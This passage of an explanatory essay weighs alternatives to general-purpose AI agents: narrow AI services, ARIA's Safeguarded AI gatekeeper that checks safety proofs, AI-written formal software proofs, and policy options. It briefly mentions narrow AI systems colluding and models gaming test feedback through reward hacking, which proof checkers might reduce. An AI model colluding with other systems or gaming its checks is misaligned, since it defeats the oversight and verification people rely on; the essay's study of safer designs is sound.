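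They want work on both to proceed at the same time because nobody knows how soon dangerous agents will arrive. That is a sensible hedge for researchers, but a government could still put conditions on its funding, such as paying only for the version trained from scratch, since AI companies have their own reasons to buy guardrails.

### Collections of narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks customers need AI services rather than one AI that can do everything. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third look for faults in those designs.

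Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, because some of them would develop new services on request. AI would still speed up its own development, but through research in which people use AI tools to build better ones. No single system would need lasting goals or a plan to improve itself.

Drexler's proposal allows for agents with narrow jobs, such as driving a car. Bengio and colleagues agree that such agents could be safe enough if developers limit both what the AI knows and what it can do. They are more worried than Drexler that narrow systems might collude. Drexler thinks developers can prevent that fairly easily, for instance by using systems with different origins and giving them different information.

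Specialised scientific models show that a narrow design can serve its users well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and a public database holds more than 200 million of its predictions. The company's GraphCast, published in 2023, produces a ten-day global weather forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested. A biologist or forecaster loses nothing by using these models instead of a chatbot, and neither model can send an email, write a computer virus or make plans.

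AlphaFold mostly replaced slow laboratory work, and GraphCast competes with simulations on supercomputers. Narrow models like these reduce the use of frontier agents only where an agent would otherwise have done the job. They can also increase it, because an agent is more useful to a drug company if it can run AlphaFold. Narrow models aren't automatically safe, since one that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin.

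Narrow services are least attractive when a job spans several fields or nobody can describe it fully in advance. Someone then has to divide up the work, choose a service for each part and resolve any contradictions between the results. Customers often pay for an agent so that they don't have to do this themselves.

General models have also moved into fields that once relied on specialised ones, such as robotics, where engineers long programmed or trained robots for particular tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it further on robot data. RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had been trained mainly on robot data. Google has since built robot controllers on Gemini, its main general-purpose model. Training on web data apparently helps robots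 handle new objects and instructions, which is hard for a narrow design to match.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build an alternative that relied on proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. In the original plan, an AI would propose a way of running a system such as a power grid, together with a proof that the system would stay within agreed limits. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof and reject any proposal whose proof failed.

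Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that such a proof needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification of what counts as acceptable, and a certificate, which is the evidence that the system meets the specification. A specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Certificates are useful because they can be easy to check even when they are very hard to find.

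Some certificates take the form of a danger score, V. Suppose a score for the state of a power grid meets three conditions:

- V is never negative
- V is at least 1 during a blackout
- with the AI in control, V never rises on average from one moment to the next

It then follows that

P(a blackout ever happens) ≤ V at the start

If V starts at 0.001, the chance of a blackout is at most 0.1 percent, however long the AI stays in control. The gatekeeper only has to confirm the three conditions. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works or how another AI found the score.

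The guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot to include ice storms, the proof doesn't cover them. *AI and World Models* makes the same point about all safety proofs, since each depends on some description of the world.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses for the gatekeeper. Customers in these industries could plausibly accept such a system instead of a general agent, because they have a well-defined problem and little need for unrelated abilities. The main drawback for them would be the work of describing the problem precisely. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before identifying the most promising uses. Describing the problem precisely enough would be impractical for most office work, because nobody can write a mathematical specification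 of a good sales email.

But this may not replace much use of frontier agents. Ammann argues that people miss out on useful applications of AI because they don't trust it enough. If grid operators won't let any AI control their equipment today, a proof of safety would bring AI into a new industry, probably with little risk, rather than replace an agent already in use there.

#### Why ARIA changed course

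ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to customers than a general chat interface. The plan made sense if companies kept the most dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA has since concluded that they won't.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, explained part of the change. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been holding a competition to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, but he now thought general models would soon have many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. Ammann adds that countries are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

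ARIA had the money and a sympathetic director, but still concluded that a specialised AI system would be out of date too soon to be worth building. This is strong evidence against specialised AI as a substitute for general-purpose agents in research, though it is one funder's judgement about one kind of work. AlphaFold, for example, is still useful to biologists.

ARIA's programme began by looking for a substitute for frontier AI, but it now mostly funds tools that complement it. The new tools are designed for fleets of AI agents to use. ARIA will publish them as open source, and Dalrymple hoped that frontier companies would train their next models with them. A model can't easily game a proof checker's feedback, because a proof has to cover every case and not just a few tests. Training with this feedback might reduce reward hacking. It should also make frontier models better at mathematics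 and programming, which is a capability spillover.

ARIA has also turned to cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a call that closed in July 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds software and verifies it with AI, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that attacks the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so its most important results are not yet available.

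### Proofs that need a frontier model

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software. Such proofs used to take experts years. The best-known one, for the operating-system core seL4, took about 20 person-years.

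The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Testing can't cover every input, since a computer trying a billion a second would need almost 600 years to get through all those of just eight characters. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the project automatically turned each test into a precise statement, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

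*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more lines than anyone will ever read, but nobody needs to read them because a small, well-understood program checks them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) had argued that this kind of checking makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker will reject any nonsense a model writes and the model can try again.

The guarantees for the 123 libraries are limited. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 specific entry points in the code, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers use. Even a program that never crashes can behave badly, for example by sending a password to the wrong person.

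Google DeepMind went further in that respect the following month, though with only one program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has key security properties. One of these, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions.

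The safety tools in all these projects depend on frontier AI, whereas in other cases a frontier model can't be released without a safeguard. If a government paid to verify more software, some of the money would therefore go to frontier developers. Kleppmann also expects cheaper proofs to increase demand for AI by making its code easier to trust. People can't carefully review all the code that AI now writes, but he would prefer AI's code to handwritten code if the AI also proved it correct. Proofs would remove one of the main reasons not to let AI write important software.

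Even so, verification looks like a good use of a subsidy. Using AI more to write proofs carries little risk, since the proof checker rejects mistakes. A finished proof protects everyone who uses the code, including people who never use AI, and needs no further help from a model until someone changes the code. Solar panels also relied at first on the technology they were meant to replace, since many of the factories that made them ran on coal power.

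The dependence also shouldn't be used to argue against slowing capability research. The models that wrote these proofs already exist, and under a cap people could still use them to verify more software.

Paying for proofs alone may not be enough to get verified software into use. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why such software is rare: the tools are missing for some programming languages, the work is expensive, and people may not adopt the verified code. AI has made the work much cheaper, but a hospital with old software still has to install the new version. Subsidizing that installation would add little to demand for frontier models.

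### Whether AI has a different principle to build on

Proofs about software rest on a different principle from testing and monitoring, but they make other programs safer and don't replace the agent. Nobody knows how to write a specification for "never deceive the user" that a checker could verify. Narrow services use much the same neural networks as frontier models, with less knowledge and fewer powers. Scientist AI comes closest to a new principle because it is meant to have no goals, but it would also use neural networks, and its first version would be a modified frontier model.

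The deeper difficulty is that removing the danger from an AI agent also removes part of what customers want. Solar power can replace coal without this problem because smoke is only a by-product, which nobody who buys electricity wants. People who buy an AI agent want it to pursue a goal without supervision, which is also what Bengio and colleagues consider dangerous. Substitution could work well for predictions, explanations and designs, where customers lose little, but customers who want to hand over a job completely would lose most of what they were paying for.

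A substitute for frontier agents also has to compete with a product that improves every few months. Solar companies, by contrast, had decades to bring down their costs, because coal power in 2020 was much the same product as in 1980. The agents' lead may keep growing until a government pays enough researchers to switch to the substitute, as with fossil technology in the model of clean and dirty research. ARIA's £59 million and LawZero's donations are tiny compared with what that would take.

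Private investors will fund a different kind of AI if they expect it to be more capable. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI, a company founded by another pioneer of deep learning, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. That is more than ten times ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. AMI promises technology that copes with the real world better than products like ChatGPT, and greater safety isn't its main selling point. AI built on a new principle can be more capable without being any safer.

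Supporters of safer designs have one advantage over the early backers of solar power. AI developers can predict fairly well how much a training run of a given size will cost, so a group with a promising design could estimate how much money it needs for a serious attempt. The group still wouldn't know whether the design would work, which is a reason to pay for small experiments first and for LawZero to publish its failures as well as its successes.

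Governments could also reserve certain jobs for AI without goals, or for AI with a proof that it meets safety requirements, so these substitutes wouldn't have to win every customer in an open market. Governments often require safer products that cost more or do less, as with cars and medicines. Screening orders for synthetic DNA needs a reliable estimate of danger, and running a water plant needs firm limits on what the controller can do. Neither job needs a general-purpose agent, so such a rule would burden those customers relatively little.
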